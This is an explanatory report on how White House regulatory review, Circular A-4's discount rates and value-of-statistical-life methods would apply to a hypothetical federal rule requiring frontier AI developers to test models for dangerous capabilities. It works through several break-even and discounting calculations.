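# White House cost-benefit review and Circular A-4 applied to AI regulation

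## How the White House reviews federal rules, and which AI rules it reaches

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and losses, in money where possible. Federal agencies in the United States have had to do this for their largest regulations since the 1970s. Since 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), has checked their analyses before regulations take effect. Congress created OIRA in 1980, and it has stayed small, with between forty and sixty staff since 1990 according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026). Both men worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006, Graham as its head.

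An agency compares a rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. OMB's manual for writing these analyses is Circular A-4. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024), a primer for members of Congress, treats "regulatory impact analysis" as a broader term than "cost-benefit analysis" because the document may also cover who gains and who bears the costs, or which option reaches a fixed goal at the lowest cost. According to the primer, agencies do not typically decide on the numbers alone, but also consider statutes and the administration's priorities.

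White House review of federal rules is based on executive orders, which are instructions from the President to the executive branch. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 (1981) required agencies to send their major rules to OMB with an impact analysis and, so far as the law allowed, to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still the governing text. Under it, benefits must "justify" the costs, a softer test that leaves room for effects that can't be given a dollar value. Barack Obama's Executive Order 13563 (2011) reaffirmed Clinton's order and allowed agencies to consider values that are hard to measure, such as fairness and human dignity. Presidents can change these requirements without Congress, and recent Presidents have done so.

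### An imagined AI rule, from draft to court

Suppose the Commerce Department wants to require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to test each new model for dangerous capabilities and hold back any that fail. The department needs a statute that gives it this power and a place for the rule in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules. Since 2025, no agency may issue a rule that is missing from the latest edition unless a statute requires it or OMB's director has approved it in writing.

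The department's economists then draft the impact analysis. "Benefits" here means the benefits of regulating, so they include the AI harms that the rule prevents, such as cyberattacks or deaths. Costs include the good that AI would have done sooner without the rule. If a model would have sped up drug discovery and the rule delays it for six months, the loss to patients counts as a cost, along with the expense of testing. The economists must also compare the plan with feasible alternatives, such as a duty to publish test results without any power to block release.

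OIRA reviews a draft rule only if the rule is significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm a sector, competition, jobs, or public health and safety. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's work, alters federal grant or loan programs, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Rules that qualify on economic grounds need a full analysis that quantifies costs and benefits and compares alternatives, while the others need only a shorter assessment. A frontier AI rule would almost certainly raise novel issues, and it would probably also meet the $100 million threshold, given the revenue that leading models now generate.

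President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised the dollar threshold from $100 million to $200 million in April 2023. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, as Graham and Noe record, and the threshold returned to $100 million. The Congressional Research Service's primer predates the change and gives the higher figure. In *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation, counted 345 rules above the $100 million threshold in the government's 2026 agenda. The rescission also allowed OIRA's desk officers, the career staff who handle each agency's drafts, to again call in a rule for review because it is novel. Under Biden, only OIRA's administrator could do that.

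OIRA has up to 90 days to review a draft rule, and the deadline can be extended. Its staff question the analysis and send the draft across the government for comment. An AI rule would likely go to the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the President's science adviser. Companies and advocacy groups can ask for meetings. Staff resolve most disagreements by editing the draft. Sometimes an agency withdraws its draft, and very occasionally OIRA returns one with a public letter of objection, as it did 14 times in 2001.

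If OIRA clears the draft, the department publishes it with the analysis and takes comments from anyone, usually for about 60 days. AI companies would presumably argue that the analysis underestimates the costs, and safety groups that it underestimates the benefits. The department has to answer the serious points, revise the rule and send the final version to OIRA for another review.

Congress can still cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by simple majority in both chambers and with the President's signature. Graham and Noe count 42 such cancellations up to February 4, 2026, 22 of them in Trump's second term. Costs and benefits have no formal role in the vote. The agency may not reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless a new statute authorizes it, so a department that lost a frontier AI rule this way would be worse off than if it had never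 issued one.

After White House review, a rule can still be challenged in court. A company cannot sue to enforce Executive Order 12866, so it must sue under a statute, usually the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells judges to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, or else the statute behind the rule. Judges have often been lenient when applying the arbitrariness standard to cost-benefit work. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a data-collection rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, although the agency had put no figure on the benefit of preventing future financial crises. The judges wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable." They decided that case under the commission's own statute, but Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, argued in 2018 that the principle holds for arbitrariness review generally, and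 that a court should uphold even a $600 million rule against financial crises when nobody can quantify the rule's benefit. The same reasoning would protect a rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes.

### What the orders of 2025 added

Congress gave independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, some autonomy from the White House, and earlier presidents had exempted them from its review of rules. Executive Order 14215, of February 18, 2025, ended the exemption. Clark (2025), as OIRA's acting head, confirmed in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that the definition of "agency" now includes them, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. An AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would therefore go through the same review as one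 from the Commerce Department.

Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on January 31, 2025, added a second requirement for new rules. An agency that proposes a rule must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the savings must offset the new rule's costs. From fiscal year 2026 onward, OMB's director also sets a yearly cap on the net cost of each agency's rules. The cap can be negative, which requires the agency to reduce the total cost of its rules.

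This second calculation, for the ten-for-one accounts, counts only costs and cost savings. Clark told agencies that Executive Order 12866 still governs and that they must still weigh benefits when deciding whether to regulate. The accounts convert future amounts to present value at a discount rate of 7% a year. A testing rule that costs developers $150 million a year for ten years would have a present value cost of about $1.05 billion at the start of the first year. Unless its cap left room, Commerce would have to find savings of similar present value elsewhere, no matter how much harm the rule prevented.

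OMB's director can approve exceptions. A rule that Congress has ordered by a fixed deadline can go ahead, but the agency must find the offsets as soon as practicable afterwards. The order also exempts national security rules, though Clark's guidance sets two conditions. The cost-benefit analysis must show that national security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and, for binding rules, OIRA must agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip public comment. A frontier AI rule written at an ordinary pace, with public comment, would be unlikely to meet the second condition.

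The hurdle has not stopped all new regulation. Crews looked at 64 economically significant actions that agencies had recently completed and found 25 that the administration labels deregulatory, 12 regulatory and 27 neither. The ratio of deregulatory to regulatory actions is about two to one, but the true ratio may be higher because repeals of smaller rules and guidance documents also count toward the ten. Removing a rule has also become easier than making one. According to the National Law Review, OMB expects some repeals to proceed without a comment period and asks agencies to consider deregulation as a public benefit in its own right.

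### The 2020 memorandum on AI

One OMB memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), deals directly with AI regulation. Vought, then OMB's director, sent the memorandum, known as M-21-06, to all agency heads on November 17, 2020, to carry out an earlier Trump order on American leadership in AI. It concerns AI that private companies develop and deploy. *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (Crowell & Moring, 2020), a law firm's summary, lists its main parts as ten principles for deciding whether regulation is necessary and four alternatives to regulation, including voluntary standards and pilot programs.

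The memorandum generally discourages regulating early. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, quotes its warning against "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard." Under the memorandum, agencies should compare the risk of an AI system with the risk of whatever it would replace. The baseline for a self-driving car is a human driver, but the baseline is much less clear for a model that could help someone build a weapon. The memorandum is aimed at specialized systems and excludes "general" AI from its scope, so its bearing on a frontier AI rule is debatable.

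M-21-06 is probably still in force. The White House list of OMB memoranda from January 2025 to June 2026 includes no title indicating that it was rescinded, and the order behind it remains on the administration's list of AI orders. This evidence is weak because the list of memoranda omits those issued before 2025.

### What the review does not reach

OIRA reviews what federal agencies issue. An AI statute passed by Congress does not need a regulatory impact analysis, although the rules that agencies later make under it do go through review. OIRA does not review state laws either, and states have been active. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points to laws on frontier models in New York and California. The federal response has also bypassed OIRA. A draft bill in Congress would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against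 Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

Directives to a single company also fall outside Executive Order 12866, which covers only statements of general applicability, so they need no cost-benefit analysis, however much they cost. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign user from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the news report *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), and the company had to take both offline for more than two weeks. Executive Order 14192 has a wider definition that covers some such directives, but it has an exemption for national security.

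Voluntary arrangements are currently the largest gap in White House review of frontier AI rules. In spring 2026, some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, instead gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a label that depends on classified tests of its hacking ability. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

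No rulemaking appears to have taken place, since the order directs no agency to write a rule for AI developers and press reports on the framework describe none. Officials met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without a rule, there is no comment period and no duty to publish an impact analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone weighed the costs and benefits.

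### Could the analysis itself stop a frontier AI rule?

A 2024 study of this question draws on the literature on regulation and conversations with a few people who knew the process, including a former OIRA adviser and two administrative lawyers. It goes through the steps in order and examines who could use a cost-benefit analysis to stop a rule. According to the author, most of the study's judgments rest on two to four sources or conversations, and some rest on one.

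The danger looked small at OIRA. Agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review, according to Susan Dudley, another former head of the office, and the study argued that weak analysis was seldom the reason. The percentage doesn't capture any cases in which agencies dropped or softened a rule before review because they expected trouble. The study also argued that most analyses are too thin to give OIRA much to work with. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found only 37 in which the agency had quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. The study concluded that political will generally overrides OIRA's economic objections when an administration wants a strict rule.

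The courts seemed a somewhat greater threat, though still a modest one. Agencies lose about 30% of the cases against their rules, but few of those cases are decided on the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. The study concluded that the analysis would probably not stop a frontier AI rule. Its main uncertainties were judges and a change of administration, and the situation has since changed on both.

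The orders of 2025 fit the point about political will, which now favors fewer rules. OMB's director can use the cost cap to block an expensive rule whatever its benefits, but can also approve an exception in writing. A President could therefore get a frontier AI rule past the cap, or refuse one with little need for the cost-benefit analysis. Trump's first term, when the ratio was two for one, suggests that such caps do less than their wording implies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2021 that three of the five agencies it examined had postponed no planned rules because of the caps, though the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects. The ratio is now ten for one, so the earlier record may understate its effect.

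The study's conclusion is most outdated when applied to the courts, where a President's wishes count for little. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide the best reading themselves. For the imagined rule, this is first a problem of legal authority, because Commerce could not read an older statute broadly to cover AI models and count on deference, even if the rule's benefits were enormous.

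Graham and Noe go further and argue that *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis necessary. In that case the Supreme Court cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Many statutes use words like "appropriate," and lower courts have applied the idea. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down a rule requiring tracking devices on fishing boats because the slight benefits bore no rational relationship to the costs. In 2026 a federal court in Texas vacated a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notices, partly on similar grounds.

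Their argument goes slightly further than the evidence supports. *Loper Bright* was about who interprets statutes, and the fishing-boat decision came a year before it. The recent rulings of this type that they cite come mainly from Texas and from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Still, opponents of a national rule often have some choice of where to sue, and an AI company could well choose Texas. A frontier AI rule would be hard to defend there because its costs would be immediate and easy to document, while its benefits would depend on the chance of a disaster that has not happened. The Supreme Court has also become less patient with agencies that answer criticism poorly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it suspended an air pollution plan because the agency had not responded properly to comments. An administration can get a thin analysis through OIRA, but its lawyers would then have to defend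 it in court.

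## Circular A-4 and the discounting of distant harms

A frontier AI rule would cost money now to prevent harm later, so its analysis has to compare effects in different years. Under Circular A-4, agencies do this by reducing future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, because most people prefer a benefit sooner and because money not spent today can earn a return. OMB issued the circular in 2003. It changed the discount rate when it revised the circular in 2023, and again when it returned to the 2003 text in 2025.

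### How discounting works

The present value of a future benefit is

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the benefit after removing inflation, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. Suppose a rule would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At 7%, (1 + r)^t is 1.07 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 868, so the benefit is worth about $1.15 billion today. An agency using that rate could not justify spending $2 billion now to prevent the damage. At 3% the benefit is worth $52 billion, and at 2% it is worth $138 billion.

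If the same damage is ten years away, the three figures are $508 billion, $744 billion and $820 billion. Moving from 7% to 2% multiplies the benefit by 120 when the harm is a century away, but by 1.6 when it is a decade away. For an AI catastrophe expected within ten years, the choice of rate would seldom decide whether a rule passes.

It matters more whether the analysis counts the people who would have lived after the catastrophe, and the discount rate determines how much counting them changes the result. If the catastrophe causes the same loss every year from then on, losses after the first century make up about 0.1% of the discounted total at a 7% rate, about 5% at 3% and about 14% at 2%. An agency that counts later generations but discounts at 7% therefore gets almost the same answer as one that ignores everyone beyond the first hundred years.

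### The 2003 and 2023 texts

OMB published a draft of the new circular in April 2023 and the final version that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reviews the two versions section by section and finds that the final one kept most of the draft's changes to the 2003 text but raised the default discount rate from 1.7% to 2%.

| | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (rescinded) |
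|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7%, with results at both | 2%, with an update every three years |
| Rate for later generations | 3% and 7%, plus an optional lower rate | Falls in steps to 1.1% |
| Time horizon | Long enough to cover all important effects | The same, with a warning against stopping early |
| Effects abroad | Separate from the main results | In the main results in some cases |
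| Catastrophic harm to future generations | Only a general passage on fairness between generations | A footnote on long-run effects, at least in the draft |
| Risk aversion | None by default | Allowed, with a formula |
| Irreversible effects | More research before large or irreversible investments | Also a warning about the cost of delay |

The 2023 discount rate declines in small steps that start late. OMB's *Current and Historical Estimates of the Social Rate of Time Preference* (2023) kept the rate at 2% for effects up to 2079, then lowered it by a tenth of a point at a time to 1.1% for effects from 2164 to 2172.

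Effects abroad matter for AI regulation because a catastrophe would probably also harm people in other countries, and the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. Under the 2003 text, an agency's main results cover US citizens and residents. The 2023 text kept that focus but let agencies count effects on people abroad in some situations, for example when doing so might encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. OMB generally required agencies that counted benefits to foreigners to count foreigners' compliance costs too. OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* pointed out that agencies had long counted costs to the foreign shareholders of regulated firms.

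The passage most relevant to AI catastrophe was a footnote in OMB's 2023 draft of *Circular A-4*. When a rule might prevent a catastrophic event, the footnote allowed, but did not require, agencies to consider "the long-run effects on others—including future generations" as well as the effects on people immediately affected. It left open whether people who would never be born because of a catastrophe count as affected by it. The footnote probably survived into the final version. Febrizio and colleagues report that OMB clarified where an analysis should begin and end, and they mention no deletion, but their article does not cover every footnote.

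The change on risk aversion could have made a large difference for rules meant to prevent disasters. Under the 2003 text, an agency by default treats a 1% chance of losing $90,000 as equal to a certain loss of $900. Most people would pay more than $900 to remove that risk, which is why they buy insurance. In 2023 OMB dropped the default and gave agencies a way to calculate the extra amount. OMB assumed that when a person's income falls by 1%, an extra dollar becomes about 1.4% more valuable to them. For someone with $100,000 to spend in a year, removing the risk is then worth about $3,700, roughly four times the $900 expected loss, and the gap widens as the possible loss grows.

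The two texts also differ on irreversible effects. In 2003 OMB advised agencies facing serious uncertainty to consider more research before they regulate, especially where a rule requires large or irreversible upfront investments. For a frontier AI rule, that advice favors delay. OMB's 2023 draft added that delay can be especially costly when the harm itself is irreversible, which favors acting early.

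### The return to the 2003 text

The 2023 text applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, Executive Order 14192, which also created the ten-for-one rule, ordered a return to the 2003 text. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, dates the rescission to February, presumably because OMB acted on the order then. In April, OMB also replaced the 2023 version of Circular A-94, its companion manual for federal spending programs, with the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

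The 2003 text leaves some room for a lower rate. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) quotes the circular's statement that today's society "must act with some consideration" of future citizens' interests, since they cannot take part in the decision. OMB suggested discounting in the usual way and adding a discussion of how the rule would affect later generations. An agency whose rule has important effects across generations may also show results at a lower, positive rate, but it still has to report net benefits at 3% and 7%.

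OMB's main reason for discounting across generations was that later generations will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. This is reasonable for most rules but not for a rule against catastrophe, because its benefit arises in the futures where people would otherwise be much poorer or dead.

OMB does not appear to have issued a newer Circular A-4. In March it updated some of the discount rates in Circular A-94, but it stated that the new rates do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

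### The dispute over the rate

The 2% discount rate is based on returns on government bonds. Someone who buys a long-term Treasury bond gives up spending now for spending later at almost no risk, so the return after inflation indicates how much people discount the future. OMB used this reasoning to set a 3% rate in 2003 and kept it until 2023, although OIRA says one common measure of the return was below 3% in every quarter after 2003. For the 2023 draft, OMB averaged the returns on ten-year bonds from 1993 to 2022 and got 1.7%. In the final version, it switched to a price index that better reflects how shoppers substitute cheaper goods, which raised the rate to 2%.

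Bond returns vary a good deal, though. The real rate on 30-year bonds was 3.2% in 2001, −0.3% in 2021 and 2.5% in 2024 (OMB 2023), so the 3% discount rate looks less outdated now than it did in 2021. The 2023 text's three-year updates would have followed such swings, but the restored text doesn't schedule any updates.

A deeper objection is that bond prices cannot settle which discount rate to use. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft* argued that "society" has no time preference, since it is a collection of people with different values who live at different times. It asked OMB to call the choice of rate normative and to drop the 1.7% figure. The case for calling the choice normative is persuasive for very distant effects, because savers buy bonds for themselves and perhaps their children, and no market reflects the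 interests of people two centuries from now. But the same objection applies to the 3% rate, which OMB also took from bond returns.

The argument for 7% is that money companies spend on compliance may come out of investment, and in 2003 OMB expected private capital to earn about 7% a year. If a dollar earned 7% a year and the returns were reinvested, it would grow to $868 in a century. A rule that cost a dollar and produced less than $868 of benefit 100 years later would then leave later generations worse off than the investment would have. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University think tank that favored the revision, called the 2003 rates outdated and objected that 7% in particular heavily devalues effects on future generations.

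The calculation assumes that all returns are reinvested. If people spend the returns each year, a dollar of investment yields seven cents a year, and at a 2% discount rate that stream is worth $3.50. Economists call this conversion factor the shadow price of capital. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *OMB Proposes Science-Based Guidance for Modernizing Regulatory Review* describes the draft's plan to replace the 7% rate with such a factor. In this simple case, an agency would multiply any displaced investment by 3.5 and then discount everything at 2%. It could justify giving up as much as $39 billion of investment to prevent the $1 trillion loss a century from now, compared with $1.15 billion at 7%. The shadow price is the better method for long horizons because companies and their shareholders are unlikely to reinvest every dollar of returns for a hundred years.

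Supporters of the 7% discount rate have also defended it as an allowance for risk. Private investments earn more than bonds partly because they do badly when the whole economy does badly. By contrast, a rule that prevents a catastrophe is most valuable when things would otherwise have gone very wrong, so an adjustment for risk should lower its discount rate. The final 2023 text allowed agencies to adjust the rate according to how a rule's effects move with the economy, if they could not adjust for risk more directly.

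### Why the rate might fall over time

Nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century, and this uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today in the first case and about $1 billion in the second, which averages to $185 billion. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same result, although the average of the two rates is 4%. For a benefit ten years away, the equivalent rate is 3.5%. The high-rate case contributes less to the average as the horizon lengthens, so the equivalent rate falls toward the lowest plausible rate.

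Farber describes a consensus in the literature for declining discount rates, and Britain and France already use them. OMB pointed out in 2003 that, with declining rates, an agency may reach a different verdict on the same rule just by analyzing it later, with no new facts about the harm. That is awkward but seems less serious than applying one rate to the next two centuries as if that rate were certain.

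Some of the peer reviewers OMB consulted on the draft wanted agencies to show results at more than one rate. Cordes, one of the eight reviewers, supported a revision with caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). Agencies have good reason to use several rates when effects lie far in the future, because a single figure does not show how much the conclusion depends on the rate. The 2003 text requires two rates, but both are above the 2% that OMB derived from bond returns in 2023, so an agency could comply without showing how a rule performs at 2% or below.

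### The proposal for a zero rate

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that studies how law should handle AI and other large risks, commented on the draft in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023). It welcomed the footnote on catastrophes but wanted it strengthened. It proposed a minimum time frame for every analysis, so that agencies would always look at long-run effects, even if they then found them negligible. It also noted that the draft told agencies to cover "important" effects that are "likely" to result from a rule. An agency could read those words as excluding an improbable disaster, so the institute asked OMB to state that catastrophic and existential risks qualify even at very low probability.

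The minimum time frame would make little difference for an AI catastrophe expected within a decade, because almost any analysis would cover that period. Clarifying "important" and "likely" would make more difference, because an agency could otherwise exclude the catastrophe before applying a discount rate. According to Febrizio and colleagues, OMB asked in the final version for an end point late enough to capture all the benefits and costs. That standard is looser than a fixed minimum.

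Winter and colleagues' most radical request was a zero discount rate for irreversible harm. They argued that discounting assumes a resource is worth more today because its owner can invest it and have more later. Nobody can invest an extinct species or an exhausted mineral, so they saw no reason to discount its future value. They said that releasing an advanced AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may also be irreversible.

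In a reply cited in a footnote to the comment, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell argue that a zero discount rate can justify postponing protective programs. Suppose $1 billion would save 100 lives today, and the same program will be available at the same price later. Invested at 3%, the money doubles in about 24 years and could then save 200 lives. If future lives are not discounted, waiting is better. The same reasoning applies again 24 years later, so the government never spends the money. The argument for a zero rate covers only the resource under threat and leaves out the return that the money for protecting it can earn.

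The reply is weaker against a catastrophe that may come soon, because the government cannot buy the protection after the event. But at a zero rate, a catastrophe that causes a loss every year forever has an infinite total loss, so any reduction in its probability would justify any finite cost. A very low positive rate avoids this problem. At 0.1%, the permanent loss is worth about 1,000 times the annual loss, which is enormous but still lets an agency compare rules. The 2003 text already permits an agency to show such a figure alongside its results at 3% and 7%.

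## Putting a dollar value on catastrophic AI risk

Before an agency can discount a catastrophe, it needs a dollar figure for the harm. Most of that figure would come from deaths, which agencies price using the value of a statistical life. Economists derive this value from people's choices about small risks. If workers demand about $1,000 more a year for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies rely mainly on such wage comparisons. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

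The benefit of a safety measure, before discounting, is then a product:

benefit = cut in probability × deaths if the catastrophe happens × value of a statistical life

A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an event that would kill 100 million people prevents 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, the reduction is worth $1 billion.

### Two estimates of what to spend

Shulman and Thornley apply this formula to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the probability of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500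 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value of $7 million per life. Even if the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result does not depend on counting future generations.

Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they expect the package to prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They consider this a low estimate and think 0.5 points is more likely, but they don't derive either number from data on the measures themselves. With their most cautious values, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if it cut the risk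 by less than about 0.06 points.

AI safety and governance also account for only a small part of the package's cost, at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemized. Most of the rest goes to pandemic defenses, which the paper argues would be worthwhile even if the only threat were outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI money achieved nothing.

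The economist Charles Jones looks at AI separately. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of the period, humanity either dies out or survives. The probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending on safety, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of the risk that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and future generations count for nothing.

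With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, that would be over $4 trillion a year. The best spending level drops to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the model includes one future generation as large as the present one.

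Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, ξTW would be 0.3, and even the first dollar of safety spending would return less than a dollar of benefit.

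The 1% risk is low compared with many AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey, released in 2024, of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The survey predates the rapid progress of the past two years, but the baseline does not rely on it. ξ is a weaker input because nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys, and Jones lets it range from 0 to 0.99. His result is a good reason to find out whether safety spending works, but it is weak support for any particular budget.

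### A break-even calculation for a rule

Both calculations assess spending and assume that AI development continues. A regulation imposes costs on developers and may also slow that development. Since nobody knows how much a frontier AI rule would reduce the risk, an agency could use break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unknown benefit must be to justify a known cost.

Suppose a rule costs $10 billion up front and might prevent a catastrophe ten years away that would kill five-ninths of 330 million Americans, or about 183 million people. At $10 million a life, the loss is $1,833 trillion, which is worth $932 trillion today at a 7% discount rate. The rule breaks even if it cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 10 billion divided by 932 trillion, or about 1 in 93,000. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even reduction is about 1 in 136,000.

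| Cost of the rule today | Cut in probability needed (at 7%) | Share of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 93,000 | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 9,300 | 1.1% |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 930 | 11% |

Delay could move a rule well down this table. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones estimated how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Suppose AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, as economists often assume, a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% is worth taking. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. The increase is so large because extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, while longer lives directly offset the lives at risk.

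The same comparison also applies to delay. Jones assumes that AI lowers the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. If a rule postponed that gain by a year, about 1.65 million more Americans would die. To offset these deaths, the rule would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe in the same year by 0.9 percentage points, over 800 times as much as the $10 billion rule needs. That 0.9-point threshold is the same for any value of a statistical life, because the harm and the benefit are both measured in lives. A sudden halving of the death rate is an extreme assumption, but a much smaller medical benefit would still outweigh the cost of running tests.

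*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, an online post that builds on the model, examines a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause improved welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value for richer people and either the discount rate was low or the cut in risk was the larger one. In the other cases, the lost growth outweighed the added safety. A testing rule that delays few models is therefore much easier to defend than a general pause.

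### Whether the inputs can bear the weight

The value of a statistical life is estimated from jobs and products with small risks, so it may not apply to the end of civilization. This is a problem for large reductions in risk, because people cannot afford to pay for them in proportion. Jones's figures imply that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is already more than a year's GDP per person. His model partly accounts for this limit, because each dollar given up hurts more as consumption falls.

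The problem is much smaller for the $10 billion rule. It would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 168,000, which is a smaller change than those in the wage studies. The benefit is worth about $30 a person today, an ordinary amount to pay for safety.

The formula treats 183 million deaths in one event like the same number of deaths in separate accidents, even though survivors of the single event would also lose their families, institutions and livelihoods. Jones acknowledges that his 2023 model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people feel that the two are not equivalent. Both points suggest that the standard value is too low. But doubling it would only halve the reduction in risk that the rule needs to achieve, and the uncertainty about how much the rule reduces risk is far larger than a factor of two.

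No agency could observe a 1-in-93,000 change in the probability of something that has never happened. It would have to estimate the change by multiplying component probabilities, much as Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes doing for the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model covered by the rule would cause a catastrophe, a 50% chance that the required tests would detect the danger, a 20% chance that the developer would otherwise have missed it, and a 10% chance that no competitor would release an equally dangerous model. The rule would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, about nine times what it needs. If the last two guesses are each four times too high, the chance is only 1 in 160,000, which is too low.

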